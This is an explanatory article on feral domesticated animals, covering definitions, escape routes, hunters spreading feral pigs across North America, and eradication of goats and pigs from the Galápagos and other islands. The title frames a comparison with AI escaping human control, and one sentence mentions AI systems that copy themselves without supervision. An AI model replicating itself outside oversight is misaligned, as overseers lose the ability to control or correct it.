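# Feral populations of domesticated animals, and the comparison with AI systems that escape human control

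## What makes an animal feral, and how domesticated stock gets loose

A feral animal lives and breeds without human management and descends mainly from domesticated ancestors. Familiar examples include pigs, goats, horses and cats. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how domesticated animals and plants become feral, lists eleven domesticated mammals with feral descendants, among them the rabbit and the dromedary camel, along with five birds, the honey bee and various farmed and aquarium fish. Eleven mammals is a lot, given that people have fully domesticated fewer than one in 200 living species of placental mammal, according to *Going Wild in the City* (Göttert and Perry, 2023). Biologists use the word feralisation for the changes, inherited or learned, that follow once management stops. These changes seldom restore the ancestral form completely.

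### Domesticated, tame, wild and stray

Domestication is the long process by which people control a population's breeding and change its inherited traits. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance in the work of Charles Darwin*, the acclimatisation societies of the later nineteenth century already used human control of reproduction as the test of domestication. Many modern definitions keep this test.

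Breeding also separates domesticated animals from tame ones. *The Australian dingo* (Ballard and Wilson, 2019) defines a tame animal as a wild one that has grown used to people and accepts some care from them, and a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people substantially influence. It uses the geographer Jared Diamond's example of Hannibal's war elephants, which were tamed wild animals, as Asian work elephants still are. A work elephant that walks off into the forest is therefore a wild elephant again, and its calves are not feral. By contrast, a cat descended from generations of unowned cats may never let a person touch it, but it still comes from domesticated stock.

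Scholars have never agreed on a definition of domestication. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compared about fifty published definitions and identified nine conditions that some include and others omit, such as ownership, intention and benefit to humans. Their own definition drops most of these and counts any heritable change in a population that results from its interactions with humans, so it includes garden weeds and city birds. They also hold that a feral population stays domesticated permanently, because evolution does not run backwards. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, proposed a definition that is much narrower in one respect, because it counts a population as domestic only if it cannot sustain itself outside surroundings that people have made. This excludes horses,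 whose herds persist without people, but includes free-living barn cats, so Lord and colleagues think it a mistake to call those cats feral. They reserve "feralisation" for cases where a domestic population has evolved to do without human surroundings, and give the dingo as their example.

The older criterion, control of breeding, is more practical for anyone following loose stock, because an observer can see when people have that control and when they lose it. Under the test that Lord and colleagues propose, a species that does well on its own no longer counts as domestic. That makes "feral horse" a contradiction in terms, although people have bred horses for some 5,500 years.

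Feral animals differ from wild ones in their ancestry, which is hard to judge by looks. Göttert and Perry point out that Europe's wild sheep descend from domestic sheep, though many Europeans think they are native. In *What do we owe feral animals?*, Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues (2026) sort animals by whether they come from domesticated stock and whether they now depend on people. A farmed sheep meets both criteria and a black bear meets neither. A zoo tiger depends on people but isn't domesticated, while a feral goat comes from domesticated stock but looks after itself. The Exmoor ponies that conservationists release to graze nature reserves also come from domesticated stock and look after themselves, but Gamborg and colleagues call them "rewilded" because people planned the change for the sake of the land.

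People also use "feral" more loosely. Australians apply it to introduced wild species such as the cane toad and the red fox, and small-animal vets may apply it to any pet that never got used to people. Some writers on AI now use it for systems that copy themselves without supervision.

A stray is an animal that has lost its owner. It may be tame and may still return home. Göttert and Perry cite a three-stage scheme in which carefully kept animals begin to roam freely when husbandry is poor, and free-roaming animals then give rise to a feral population that gets nothing from people. Strays are in the middle stage. If their young survive and breed outside, the population gradually becomes feral. Dogs show how unclear the distinction can be. Lord and colleagues estimate that 76 to 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and Gamborg and colleagues count stray and community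 dogs as feral while acknowledging that most of them have some relationship with people.

Cats are harder to classify because they have mostly chosen their own mates. Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien (2009), in *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication*, argue that wildcats began the process themselves by settling in the early farming villages of the Near East and mating with other cats there, so that early domestication happened through natural selection. Even so, it is too strict to read the breeding criterion as meaning that an ordinary farm cat was never quite domesticated and so cannot go feral. *Cranial volume and palate length of cats* rejects the label "semi-domesticated" because people have undoubtedly selected cats for docility, and unowned cats share their ancestry with pedigree cats.

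Gering and colleagues count cats and horses as feral even when people put out food for them, as long as the animals remain largely self-reliant and no longer serve the purpose for which people bred them. People can also bring feral animals back under management, as they did with the herds from which American longhorn cattle descend.

Some animals have been feral for so long that a government stops treating them as domestic. The Soay sheep of St Kilda, off western Scotland, descend from stock that lived almost unmanaged for 2,000 to 3,000 years, and in bad winters they starve in large numbers. Two vets petitioned the Scottish Parliament, arguing that the welfare rules for farmed animals apply to the sheep. The Scottish Government answered that feral sheep, cats, goats and ponies generally keep the legal protection of their domestic kin, but that the Soay sheep are an exception because, unlike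 recent escapees, they no longer depend on people.

### The ways out

To become feral by accident, captive animals need only a gap in the fence and a place outside where they can feed and breed. Several of Europe's feral mammals came from fur farms, including the raccoon, the raccoon dog, the American mink, the muskrat and the coypu. Farmers had kept these species for generations and partly domesticated them before some animals escaped or were released.

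Abandonment starts with an owner who no longer wants the animal or can no longer keep it. It tends to be gradual, and it overlaps with the third route, deliberate release. One example is Sable Island, a sandbar in the Atlantic off Nova Scotia. In 1760 people landed horses, hogs and goats there, intending to let them multiply and ship off the surplus for sale. Only the horses survived. People brought in more stallions in the early nineteenth century to improve the herd, and for generations they took horses off the island for work or meat. A Canadian law ended all handling in 1961. Gamborg and colleagues report that the herd never passed clearly from managed to unmanaged in those two centuries.

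Gering and colleagues use the term "de-domestication" when people release animals to found a free-living population. One old motive is food. About a hundred years ago, for example, people put pigs on the Galápagos Islands as a reserve of meat. Others have released animals to provide hunting or fishing, or to reshape a landscape by grazing. Some act out of sympathy, as when activists open the cages on a fur farm, although they want to free the individual animals and may not be thinking about founding a population.

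In the last route, a domesticated animal mates with a wild relative, the hybrid young mate back into the wild population, and some of the domestic genes stay there. Biologists call this introgression, the lasting entry of genes from one population into another through repeated interbreeding. It doesn't require any domesticated animal to settle in the wild for long. Wild animals can also start the process. Wild yak bulls enter domestic herds and lead cows away, and herders sometimes take the hybrid offspring back in because they value the wild ancestry.

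Wolves, wild boar, coyotes and partridges have all acquired genes from domestic animals. The domestic share is around 5 to 10 per cent in the populations that Gering and colleagues cite. It is probably this small partly because many domestic gene variants harm their carriers in the wild, so selection keeps removing them. Other variants help their carriers. The variant behind black coats in North American wolves came from dogs and has spread across the continent, perhaps because it helps wolves survive. Alpine ibex acquired an immune-system gene from domestic goats, and natural selection then favoured it. Neither the wolves nor the ibex are feral, since most of their ancestry is wild, but breeding decisions that herders and dog owners made long ago still affect how they live.

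Feral populations can also be classified by this kind of mixing. An endoferal population descends from a single domesticated lineage, while an exoferal one descends from a cross with another breed, a wild relative or a different species. Gering and colleagues cite rabbits in Australia as an endoferal example, where repeated introductions left several genetically distinct feral subpopulations. Their exoferal example is chickens that cross with red junglefowl, the wild form of the same species. Polynesian voyagers carried junglefowl across the Pacific, and centuries later the descendants of those birds interbred with chickens that Europeans had brought. The free-living chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai carry genes from both.

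The distinction matters for studying how feral life changes an animal. Any inherited change in an endoferal population must have arisen after the domesticated stock got loose, whereas what looks like a new adaptation in an exoferal population may have been inherited from the wild parent. Among 23 cultivated plants that became weeds or invaders, the two origins were about equally common. Nobody has made the same count for animals, though Gering and colleagues suspect that purely endoferal cases may be in the minority.

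### Fitness, and how feral stock differs from a wild invader

Fitness means how many surviving descendants an organism leaves in a given environment, compared with others. Breeders have made the bulldog so short and stout that it can hardly mate unaided, and most litters depend on artificial insemination or other human help. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) observe in *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* that the bulldog's fitness is nonetheless high, because people like bulldogs and keep breeding them. If the same dogs were turned loose, their fitness would fall close to zero.

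In fish, a single generation in captivity has been enough to make released animals less successful in the wild. But breeders also select for quick growth and large litters, which can help a feral population establish itself. Gene variants from domestic pigs may already be raising the birth rate of wild boar near pig farms. The balance of these harms and benefits differs between species, which is part of why some go feral easily and others hardly at all.

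A wild invader is a species that was never domesticated and that spreads and does harm outside its native range, as the cane toad has done in Australia. Like wild invaders, feral animals eat native species, compete with them and pass on disease. Gering and colleagues complain that conservation research therefore tends to treat the two alike and play down the effects of domestication.

Unlike a wild toad introduced to a new place, a feral pig has traits from thousands of years of breeding for human purposes, as well as those that natural selection gave its ancestors. Some of the bred traits hinder it in the wild and others help. The long history of human care also affects where feral animals can live. Animals that tolerate people and readily accept new things can live in towns and on farmland, and because people take their livestock and pets wherever they settle, these species reach places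 they would never have reached alone.

Feral animals also have close relatives that people still keep, and some of these continue to escape. Each new escape can add to a feral population or bring more domestic genes into a wild one. Modelling work that Gering and colleagues describe found that steady, small escapes often harm wild populations more than occasional large ones. Small escapes are also harder to notice and prevent.

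Finally, feral animals have owners or admirers, whereas few people feel that way about cane toads. People feed feral cats and campaign for them. In the United States, a 1971 law protects free-roaming horses and burros. In Canada, ecologists proposed shipping the Sable Island horses out and culling them, but children campaigned by letter and a law now protects the herd. A wildlife agency that tries to remove a feral population may face a public that regards the animals as pets, heritage or somebody's property.

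Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area, while control only holds numbers down. Control has to continue, and be paid for, as long as the survivors breed. Eradication is expensive, especially for the last few animals, but the spending ends if no new animals get in. With feral stock, new animals often can get in, from a neighboring farm or by truck. Gering and colleagues judge that permanent eradication may be impossible or impractical in many of the habitats where feral animals have settled. Islands offer better odds because the sea helps keep new animals out. Introgression is the worst case for both approaches, because once domestic genes have spread through a wild population, there is no separate group of animals to remove.

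## Feral pigs in North America and their spread by hunters

Most feral pigs in North America are exoferal, meaning that they descend from both domestic pigs and Eurasian wild boar, which belong to the same species, *Sus scrofa*, and interbreed freely. Americans also call them wild hogs or feral swine. They have lived in parts of the continent for almost five centuries, but they reached most of their present range in the last forty years, and people brought many of the founding animals there.

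### From Spanish stock to hunting preserves

The first pigs in what is now the United States came to Hawaii with Polynesian settlers, perhaps as early as 1200, according to *Molecular Population Structure for Feral Swine in the United States* (McCann, Smyser and colleagues, 2018). On the mainland, Spanish explorers began releasing pigs in the sixteenth century to provide meat for later expeditions. Settlers then turned their pigs loose in the woods each year to fatten on acorns and other nuts, and some never came back. This practice continued until the states passed laws requiring farmers to fence in their stock, mostly between the 1930s and the 1960s.

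From 1890 onward, landowners also imported wild boar to shoot. The import that mattered most went to Hooper Bald, a hunting preserve in the mountains of Graham County, North Carolina, in 1912. The preserve failed as a business in 1922 (Barmentlo, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024, *Natural selection on feralization genes contributed to the invasive spread*). The boar escaped and bred with the feral pigs already living nearby, and by the late 1940s the hybrids had settled in Great Smoky Mountains National Park.

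Hunters preferred the look of these hybrids to ordinary feral pigs. Until the 1970s, people kept taking pigs from the area to start new herds elsewhere or to make existing herds look more like boar. McCann and colleagues list California, Florida, West Virginia and South Carolina among the destinations. State wildlife agencies, including some that now forbid the practice, commonly moved pigs this way from the 1950s to the 1970s.

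In 1988 feral pigs lived in only 17 US states, mainly in the Southeast, Texas and California. By 2016 they lived in 34, and their estimated number had risen from about 2.5 million to 6.9 million. *Interpreting and predicting the spread of invasive wild pigs*, a modelling study covering 1982 to 2012, found that the pigs' average northward advance sped up from 6.5 to 12.6 kilometres a year.

Feral pigs have a shorter history in Canada, where farmers began raising wild boar in the 1980s and 1990s for meat and for fenced shooting. Some escaped or were let go when the business did badly. By 2023 observers had detected feral pigs across more than a million square kilometres of the country, according to *Potential Feral Swine Expansion from Canada* by APHIS, the animal and plant health service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). APHIS researchers have used data from GPS-collared pigs to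 study whether the Canadian population could cross the prairies into northern states that have no feral pigs.

### Genetic evidence that people moved the pigs

People who release pigs illegally don't keep records, so geneticists have tried to reconstruct the pigs' movements from their DNA. The largest study of ancestry is *Mixed ancestry from wild and domestic lineages contributes to the rapid expansion* (Smyser, Tabak and colleagues, 2020). It compared DNA from 6,566 feral pigs that USDA staff had killed between 2001 and 2017 with DNA from 2,516 reference animals, mostly domestic pigs of 105 breeds and wild boar from 23 populations.

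About 97 per cent of the 6,566 feral pigs had detectable ancestry from both European wild boar and older Western farm breeds. On average, roughly half of a pig's ancestry came from those farm breeds and a third from boar. The boar share is surprisingly large, given that farm pigs had been escaping for centuries while boar releases were few and local. *Probabilistic genetic identification of wild boar hybridization* (2024) describes a stricter test, meant to support bans on keeping these animals, that classed only 63 per cent of the same pigs as having boar ancestry.

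New populations of feral pigs came from older feral ones, and recent escapes mattered little. Smyser and colleagues could trace fewer than 3 per cent of the pigs to recent releases or escapes of farm pigs, pure boar or pet pot-bellied pigs. In 23 counties these were the only feral pigs present, and by the end of the study 21 of those counties had none left.

One explanation for the large boar share is that hybrids survive and breed better. Domestic pigs have larger litters than boar, and Smyser and colleagues cite a finding from southern Italy that wild sows with some domestic ancestry have litters 40 per cent larger than those without. Barmentlo and colleagues studied 881 pigs from the Smoky Mountains and nearby states and found signs of natural selection in 79 regions of the genome, including genes that affect coat colour and skull formation. Many of the favoured variants do not occur in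 their European boar samples, so selection has not simply been making the pigs more like boar.

The other explanation is that people who stock new land choose the pigs that look most like boar, which would spread boar ancestry even if it gave the animals no advantage. Smyser and colleagues accept that this could produce the pattern they found. Fitness alone doesn't easily explain Florida, where people released boar or hybrids several times and yet boar ancestry averages only about 13 per cent. Fitness and human preference have probably both contributed, but we can't separate their effects using the ancestry figures alone.

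The locations of related pigs are better evidence of transport. McCann and colleagues compared 959 animals, including a few dozen wild boar from Spain and Iran, at 88 points in the genome. Most of the genetic groups they found occupied continuous regions, as expected if pigs spread on foot. But the group in the Smoky Mountains also dominates northern California and extends into Nevada, which fits the documented shipment of Hooper Bald stock to California. Within each of the West, the centre and the East, they also found closely similar pigs hundreds of kilometres apart.

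Tabak, Piaggio and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic factors predict movement of an invasive species*, studied the places that moved pigs came from and went to. California's pigs fell into 21 genetic groups with little natural movement between them. The movement that did occur was greater where there were more fenced game farms, hunting outfitters, pigs killed by hunters and domestic pig farms, and more public land. These are correlations, and the number of kills is weak evidence by itself that people move pigs for hunting, since hunters go where the pigs are. The link with game farms and outfitters is stronger evidence.

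Giglio and colleagues (2024), in *Feral swine genotypes and metadata used for identifying translocations*, trained neural networks to predict a pig's place of origin from its DNA. In a national sample of 16,774 pigs, they classed 20 per cent as moved by people, some of them more than 1,000 kilometres. Thomas (2026), in *Long-Distance Movements of Feral Hogs Are Coming From These Key States*, reports on a conference talk by Smyser about a later USDA analysis, which classed 18.6 per cent as moved. The analysis classed every sampled pig as moved in nine states, including Iowa, Maine, Michigan and New York. It also found pigs of Texan origin in 26 of the 38 states examined, and eleven pigs from Canada in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

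Thomas thinks people moved these pigs within the pigs' own lifetimes. That may go too far, because a piglet born in Iowa to two Texan parents would also have Texan DNA, though people would still have had to bring its family to Iowa. DNA also can't show who moved the pigs or why. The best evidence on both questions comes from Tennessee.

### Tennessee's open season

In 1999 the Tennessee Wildlife Resources Agency tried to stop feral pigs from spreading by letting hunters kill as many as they liked, anywhere in the state. The agency's *Wild Hogs* reports that the population expanded most during this period. Over about fifteen years, pigs spread from 15 of the state's 95 counties to nearly 80. Isolated populations appeared in places that had never had pigs, and the agency attributes them to people who illegally released pigs there to create hunting close to home. Ben Layton, an agency biologist,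 says in Blue Ridge Country's *Pigs with Wings* (2017) that pigs spread more in the 11 years of open season than in the 50 years before.

In 2011 the state took the wild hog off its list of big game and classed it as a destructive species, to be controlled by means other than sport hunting. It is now illegal to possess, transport or release a live hog. Landowners may still shoot hogs on their own property by day, all year and without limit. They may also trap hogs if they kill them before removing them from the trap. With an exemption from the agency, a landowner can shoot at night for part of the year and name up to ten helpers. The "ban" therefore mainly affects members of the public who hunt hogs for sport.

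Tennessee is a single state with no comparison group, and pigs were spreading through much of the country in the same years, so some of the increase would presumably have happened under any hunting rules. But gradual spread on foot doesn't explain new herds far from existing ones, which the genetic studies show were common. The open season seems to have made the spread worse, though nobody can say by how much.

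There is less evidence that the new rules have undone the damage. In WBBJ's local television report *Wild Hog Ban Causing Controversy*, the agency said trapping had stopped most of the damage in some counties. But the agency still lists nearly 80 counties as having pigs. It has also had to revisit its exemptions. The September minutes of the Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies' *Feral Swine Working Group* (2025) record that Tennessee was restricting baiting and night hunting during deer season, to keep a hog-hunting culture from returning. The state was also reconsidering the use of dogs in four counties, because commercial hunts there may be spreading pigs.

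### How many pigs have to be removed

Once pigs reach a new county, they multiply quickly. A sow can breed before she is a year old, commonly bears five or six piglets at a time, and may have two litters in a good year. Barmentlo and colleagues note that feral pigs in general reproduce at a rate closer to that of domestic pigs than to that of wild boar, so they have kept one of the main traits farmers bred into them.

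Feral pigs also eat almost anything. In the Smoky Mountains, plants make up about 90 per cent of their diet, and the acorn crop largely determines how many pigs survive the winter and breed. Elsewhere they dig up roots, raid nests and feed on crops. *Tracking wild pigs in real time and understanding their interaction with agro-ecosystems*, from the Ecological Society of America, describes research showing that pigs use farmland less when wild food is plentiful. Near farmland, a poor acorn year may therefore drive pigs into the fields and reduce their numbers less than it would in unbroken forest.

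The removal needed to hold a population level follows from its growth rate. Suppose a herd of N pigs would multiply by L in a year if nobody killed any. At the end of the year there are N × L pigs. If people then remove a share s of them, N × L × (1 − s) remain. For the herd to end the year at the size it began, that number must equal N, so

s = 1 − 1/L.

At L = 2.5, the share is 1 − 0.4, or 60 per cent. A herd of 100 pigs grows to 250, so hunters must kill 150 to bring it back to 100. If they kill 100, the herd has still grown by half.

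An annual growth factor (L) of 2.5 is high, and a herd would need plenty of food to reach it. The share of the herd that must be removed each year to hold it steady is 50 per cent at L = 2 and 33 per cent at L = 1.5. The national estimates for 1988 to 2016 imply net growth of less than 4 per cent a year, but that is growth after hunting and trapping, so it can't be used as a value for L. A herd with an L of 2.5 that is left alone for two years grows to 6.25 times its original size, and cutting it back in one go would mean removing 84 per cent of the pigs.

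The formula treats all pigs as alike, so it overstates how much trophy hunting reduces the population. Shooting a large male hardly affects the number of piglets born the next year. Sows live with their young in family groups, and a big enough trap can catch the whole group at once, whereas shooting may kill only one or two and teach the survivors to avoid hunters. Each survivor also has more food, which can raise L.

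Professionals can still remove a great many pigs by shooting. Agri-Pulse reports that in the first Texas projects under a federal pilot scheme, shooting from the air and the ground killed 50,053 pigs, while traps caught 6,182. The formula also assumes that no pigs arrive from outside. One more truckload of pigs hardly changes the result in a county that already has thousands, but it starts a new population in a county that has none.

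### Damage, disease and the federal programme

Pigs root up newly planted rows of corn and peanuts and leave ruts that a farmer must level before replanting. By then, the best weeks for planting have passed. The pigs come back when the corn ripens. Fortune (2022) interviewed Layne Chapman, a farmer near the Red River in north Texas, who first heard of a pig in his wheat in 2006 and gave up planting corn in 2016.

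Estimates of the national cost of feral pigs vary by a factor of four. Martin (2026), in *New USDA Funding Targets Feral Swine Damage*, reports that the USDA now puts it at more than $3.4 billion a year. In 2022, National Hog Farmer gave a figure of up to $2.5 billion. Park and Smith (2025), in *Feral Swine Eradication and Control Pilot Program and Crop Insurance Indemnities*, use an estimate of $800 million. These totals are not good evidence of a trend, and none of them deserves much weight.

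Tennessee's estimate is easier to judge because the method is public. In 2015, the state invited 5,000 farmers and landowners in affected counties to take a survey, and 1,620 replied. From their answers, researchers estimated $26 million in damage and nearly $2 million spent on control. People with damage to report may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the estimate.

Feral pigs carry at least 45 parasites and diseases, according to the Tennessee agency. These include swine brucellosis, which people can catch, and pseudorabies, which kills cats and dogs and threatens farmed pigs. Officials worry most about African swine fever, a viral disease that is usually fatal to pigs. It is present in Haiti and the Dominican Republic but has not reached the mainland. If feral pigs there caught it, anyone trucking them north could take it into the main pork-producing states. The USDA had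 tested about 8,000 samples by September 2025, all negative. By early 2025, its staff had also removed 6,010 feral pigs from Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which are closest to the outbreak.

Congress began paying for a national programme in 2014. It tries to eliminate pigs only in states that have few of them and aims to limit the damage elsewhere, according to APHIS's *The National Feral Swine Damage Management Program*. Its clearest success is in the states with few pigs. A programme report in the March minutes of the Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies' *Feral Swine Working Group* (2025) lists nine states that officials had declared free of feral pigs: Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York and Vermont. Staff were still checking Indiana, Washington and Wisconsin.

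Such declarations can be temporary. Maine had already confirmed a new sighting, and staff had gone back to search for and remove the animals. In four of the nine cleared states (Iowa, Maine, Minnesota and New York), the USDA's geneticists classed every sampled pig as moved by people, so these states may stay clear only as long as nobody brings in more pigs.

Results are harder to find in the states with many pigs. The pilot scheme mentioned above pays for trapping, shooting and land repairs in selected areas. Between 2020 and 2024, the USDA's conservation service put $41 million into 34 projects, which helped more than 6,700 landowners on almost 9 million acres, according to Pork Business' *USDA Feral Swine Program Commits $35 Million Toward Grants*. These figures measure effort rather than outcomes, but the March report does mention one Texas project that stopped because no pigs were left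 in its area. Congress has since renewed the scheme with $105 million over five years, and in November 2026 the USDA awarded $51.9 million to 29 projects in 13 states (Vilhauer, 2026, *USDA awards $51.9 million to combat feral swine in 13 states*).

Poison might be cheaper, but the USDA dropped one promising bait after field trials because pigs spilled it and too many songbirds died from eating the crumbs. Texas has registered a different, warfarin-based bait, but the USDA considers it too slow for its own work.

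### The argument over hunting bans

Tennessee's hunters objected that the state was protecting the hogs. The objection seemed reasonable, since an agency that wanted fewer pigs was telling hunters to stop shooting them. Hunters cost taxpayers nothing, and government trappers can't cover every area. Farmers with heavy damage tend to want every control method available. Hog hunting is also a long-standing custom in North Carolina and Louisiana, where officials describe it as an obstacle to tighter rules.

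The agencies reply that hunters' demand for pigs matters more than the number they kill. A person who enjoys hunting pigs, or sells hunts to others, needs pigs to be there next year, and so has a reason to spare some and release more. An open season adds to that incentive because anyone who stocks new land can legally hunt there. Tennessee's rules are meant to make live pigs worthless to hunters while still letting landowners kill them. Other states have followed. Kentucky prohibited wild hog hunting in June 2024 and Ohio in March 2025, and Mississippi has made it a felony to transport feral pigs.

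Some evidence from Missouri supports enforcement. Thomas reports that the share of the state's sampled pigs classed as moved fell from 13 to 9 per cent as the state stepped up enforcement and control. Because both increased together, it is unclear which caused the drop.

The agencies' argument is strongest where pigs are few or absent. Hunters there would kill hardly any pigs, so a hunting ban gives up little, and a single release can found a population that takes years to clear. The argument is weaker in a place like south Texas, where little land is left where hunters could introduce pigs, and each pig killed means one fewer eating the corn. State officials seem to recognise the difference. In September 2025 the southeastern agencies were still drafting a position on whether recreational hunting is compatible with eradication, and they expected that states with the largest populations might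 not attempt eradication.

That leaves states that have cleared their feral pigs exposed to their neighbours' laws. Texas allows people to truck live feral pigs to approved slaughterhouses and to release males on authorised hunting preserves. Thomas counts 16 states that allow some transport of live feral pigs within their borders and 11 that allow imports, often under permit. As long as people can legally sell live feral pigs in Texas, Iowa has to rely on intercepting trucks that bring them in or finding the pigs soon after someone releases them.

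## Removing feral goats and pigs from islands

Sailors once left goats and pigs on remote islands so that later crews would have fresh meat. In *Tangles of Care*, the anthropologist Paolo Bocci traces the first goats on the Galápagos Islands, about 1,000 kilometres off Ecuador, to pirates in the seventeenth century. A sea captain left pigs on Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, for the same purpose in 1807, and officials still plan to eradicate their descendants, according to ECOticias' *A sea captain left pigs near New Zealand for future navigators* (2026).

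Goats suited the purpose very well because they need little water, eat almost any plant and breed quickly. Bocci writes that fishermen put two goats on the Galápagos island of Pinta in the early 1960s and that a decade later there were more than 41,000. That can hardly be right, since the herd would have had to multiply by 2.7 every year. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) gives 41,683 as the total number of goats removed from Pinta, so Bocci's figure is probably the sum of years of hunting.

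On Isabela, the largest of the Galápagos, a belt of sharp, bare lava more than 10 kilometres wide had long confined feral goats to the south. In 1966 a park ranger saw a few on the far side, on the slopes of the Alcedo volcano. By the mid-1990s goats had turned the forest near the rim into grassland. The trees had caught moisture from the air, which dripped into pools where giant tortoises drank and bathed. The pools disappeared with the trees. Hunters killed 10,000 goats on Alcedo in 1996, but the herd made up the loss within a year.

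Pigs do more direct harm to animals. *Conservation action in the Galápagos* (Cruz, Donlan and colleagues, 2005) describes how pigs on Santiago Island ate the eggs and young of tortoises, green turtles and petrels.

### When eradication is possible

Eradication requires that hunters can reach every animal, that they remove animals faster than the survivors breed, and that no new animals arrive. A method that kills 99 per cent of a herd still fails the first condition if it cannot reach the goats in the thickest scrub. As with mainland pigs, if a herd would multiply by L in a year, hunters must remove more than 1 − 1/L of it annually to meet the second condition. The sea helps keep new animals out, but people can still bring them by boat.

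*Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (2020) adds that a campaign needs a fixed end date, because a campaign without one is just continuing control. Many attempts have failed. A review, *Feral goat eradications on islands*, attributes these failures mainly to a lack of political will, unsuitable methods and failure to find the last few animals.

### Hunting on foot, and fences

The oldest method is to hunt on foot with rifles and dogs. Santa Rosa Island, off California, is fairly open, and hunters on foot killed most of the pigs there. Of the 1,175 pigs killed, Lombardo and Faulkner (2002) attribute 816 to systematic ground hunts, 88 to hunts with dogs, 261 to shooting from the air and six to traps.

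Removing pigs from Santiago was much harder. The Galápagos National Park began killing them in 1968, at first only to protect tortoise and turtle breeding sites. In 1989, after a large increase in effort, hunters killed 1,896 pigs. The next year they killed 523 with a similar effort, and the park then cut back while pigs remained on the island. It finally eradicated them in 2000, after killing more than 18,000. In the final years hunters cut 260 kilometres of new trails through the dense highland vegetation. They also left Santiago's goats alone, because browsing kept the undergrowth low enough to get through. The hunters' dogs had no special training for pigs and would abandon one to chase a goat.

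Hunters also put out poisoned meat. Some pigs learned to avoid it, possibly because they could smell the anti-vomiting drug that the hunters had added to keep the pigs from bringing up the poison. Several times, a pig ate the head of a goat carcass and left the parts that contained poison. The hunters then switched to warfarin, and every pig that ate the warfarin bait apparently died.

A fence lets hunters clear one area at a time without animals walking back in from the next. In a trial on Auckland Island, a team cleared the pigs from a fenced peninsula of 951 hectares. But someone has to maintain the fence. McCann and Garcelon (2008) report that staff at a park on the Californian mainland walked the entire pig fence at least once a month and after every big storm.

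### Shooting from helicopters

Hunters on foot could not have covered northern Isabela, where much of the ground is brittle lava. Project Isabela, which the national park and the Charles Darwin Foundation launched in 1997, relied on two helicopters there, each carrying two or three shooters. The crews divided the island into blocks and hunted each one until they were killing fewer than five goats an hour. Then they merged neighbouring blocks and hunted them again.

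The hunters' priority was to let no goat escape on the first pass. A goat that survived an attack became wary and hid in bushes, caves or lava tunnels, and the helicopter had to drop off a shooter to go in after it. People involved told Bocci that some goats stopped running and stood still under the vegetation while the helicopter hovered overhead. Each pass killed the bolder goats, and the survivors learned to hide, so the last few thousand were much harder to kill than the first few thousand.

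### Judas goats

A Judas animal wears a tracking device and leads hunters to the remaining animals of its species. Dan Taylor and Larry Katahira described the method for feral goats in 1988. It works because goats are herd animals, and a lone goat looks for others. Hunters catch a goat, fit it with a radio collar and release it. They later follow the signal (on Isabela, after about two weeks), shoot any goats that have joined the collared one, and leave it alive to search again. The goat does the searching, which is the expensive part of hunting a sparse population. *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador* (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004) reports that hunting on foot and from the air, together with Judas goats, had cleared more than 100 islands by 2004.

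When female Judas goats became pregnant, they lost interest in other goats and stopped leading hunters to them. Their kids could also add to the population. Karl Campbell, then a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, worked on both problems. One of his papers, *Increasing the efficacy of Judas goats by sterilisation and pregnancy termination* (2005), dealt with the pregnancies. The next step was to keep the sterilised females in heat, because a female in heat moves about more, seeks out males and attracts them.

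*Development of a prolonged estrus effect for use in Judas goats* (Campbell, Baxter and colleagues, 2007) reports farm trials of hormone implants placed under the skin. The best treatment combined one implant with sterilisation and a drug that ended any pregnancy. It kept females in heat 6 to 16 times as long as sterile females without implants, and at least 82 times as long as untreated females. The second ratio is much larger, presumably because untreated females soon conceive and stop coming into heat. Project staff called the treated goats Mata Haris, after the spy. In the field, by Bocci's account, they performed about one and a half times as well as other Judas goats. The gain was useful but far smaller than the farm results might suggest, probably because lonely goats look for company whether or not they are in heat.

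From early 2005 the project released about 700 collared Judas goats across Isabela, spaced 2 to 3 kilometres apart. If two Judas goats found each other, staff moved one to an empty area. Over 465 days the crews checked on Judas goats 5,470 times and shot 3,439 feral goats found with them, or about six for every ten checks. They shot another 1,085 feral goats that were not with a Judas goat.

The method also attracts some of the strongest welfare objections. It relies on the Judas goat's need for company and repeatedly deprives her of it. National Geographic's *Galápagos Monday* calls her story tragic. Accounts differ on how cleanly the other goats died. Modern Farmer's *Exterminating the Goats of Galapagos* (2013) describes a clean shot to the head or heart, but a resident who visited Alcedo afterwards told Bocci that many goats had needed several shots. The crews left the carcasses to rot.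 Residents had proposed selling some of the meat, but the project refused because it wanted the nutrients to return to the soil.

Supporters of eradication reply that it kills fewer animals in the long run than control does. To hold a herd of N goats steady, hunters have to kill N × (L − 1) every year, where L is the factor by which the herd would otherwise grow in a year. If a herd of 80,000 would grow by a fifth each year, they have to kill 16,000 a year. After five years they would have killed as many goats as were there at the start, and would have to continue. This is a good argument against endless culling, but not against leaving the goats alone, which would mean accepting the harm to the tortoises. The argument also assumes that nobody brings the goats back.

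### What the last goats cost

The Santiago campaign served as training for the Isabela campaign, but their methods differed greatly. The figures come from Carrion and colleagues, and costs are in 2009 US dollars.

| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| By hunters on the ground | 83% | 4% |
| From helicopters | 15% | 89% |
| In Judas goat operations | 1% | 7% |
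| Duration | 64 months | 24 months |
| Total cost | $6.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |

Carrion and colleagues emphasise the cost per hectare, which fell by more than nine-tenths. That figure overstates how much the helicopters saved. Isabela is almost eight times the size of Santiago and had fewer goats, so each hectare needed less shooting. The project also cleared only the northern part of Isabela, but the per-hectare figure is based on the area of the whole island. The cost per goat fell by only a fifth, though the work took less than half the time.

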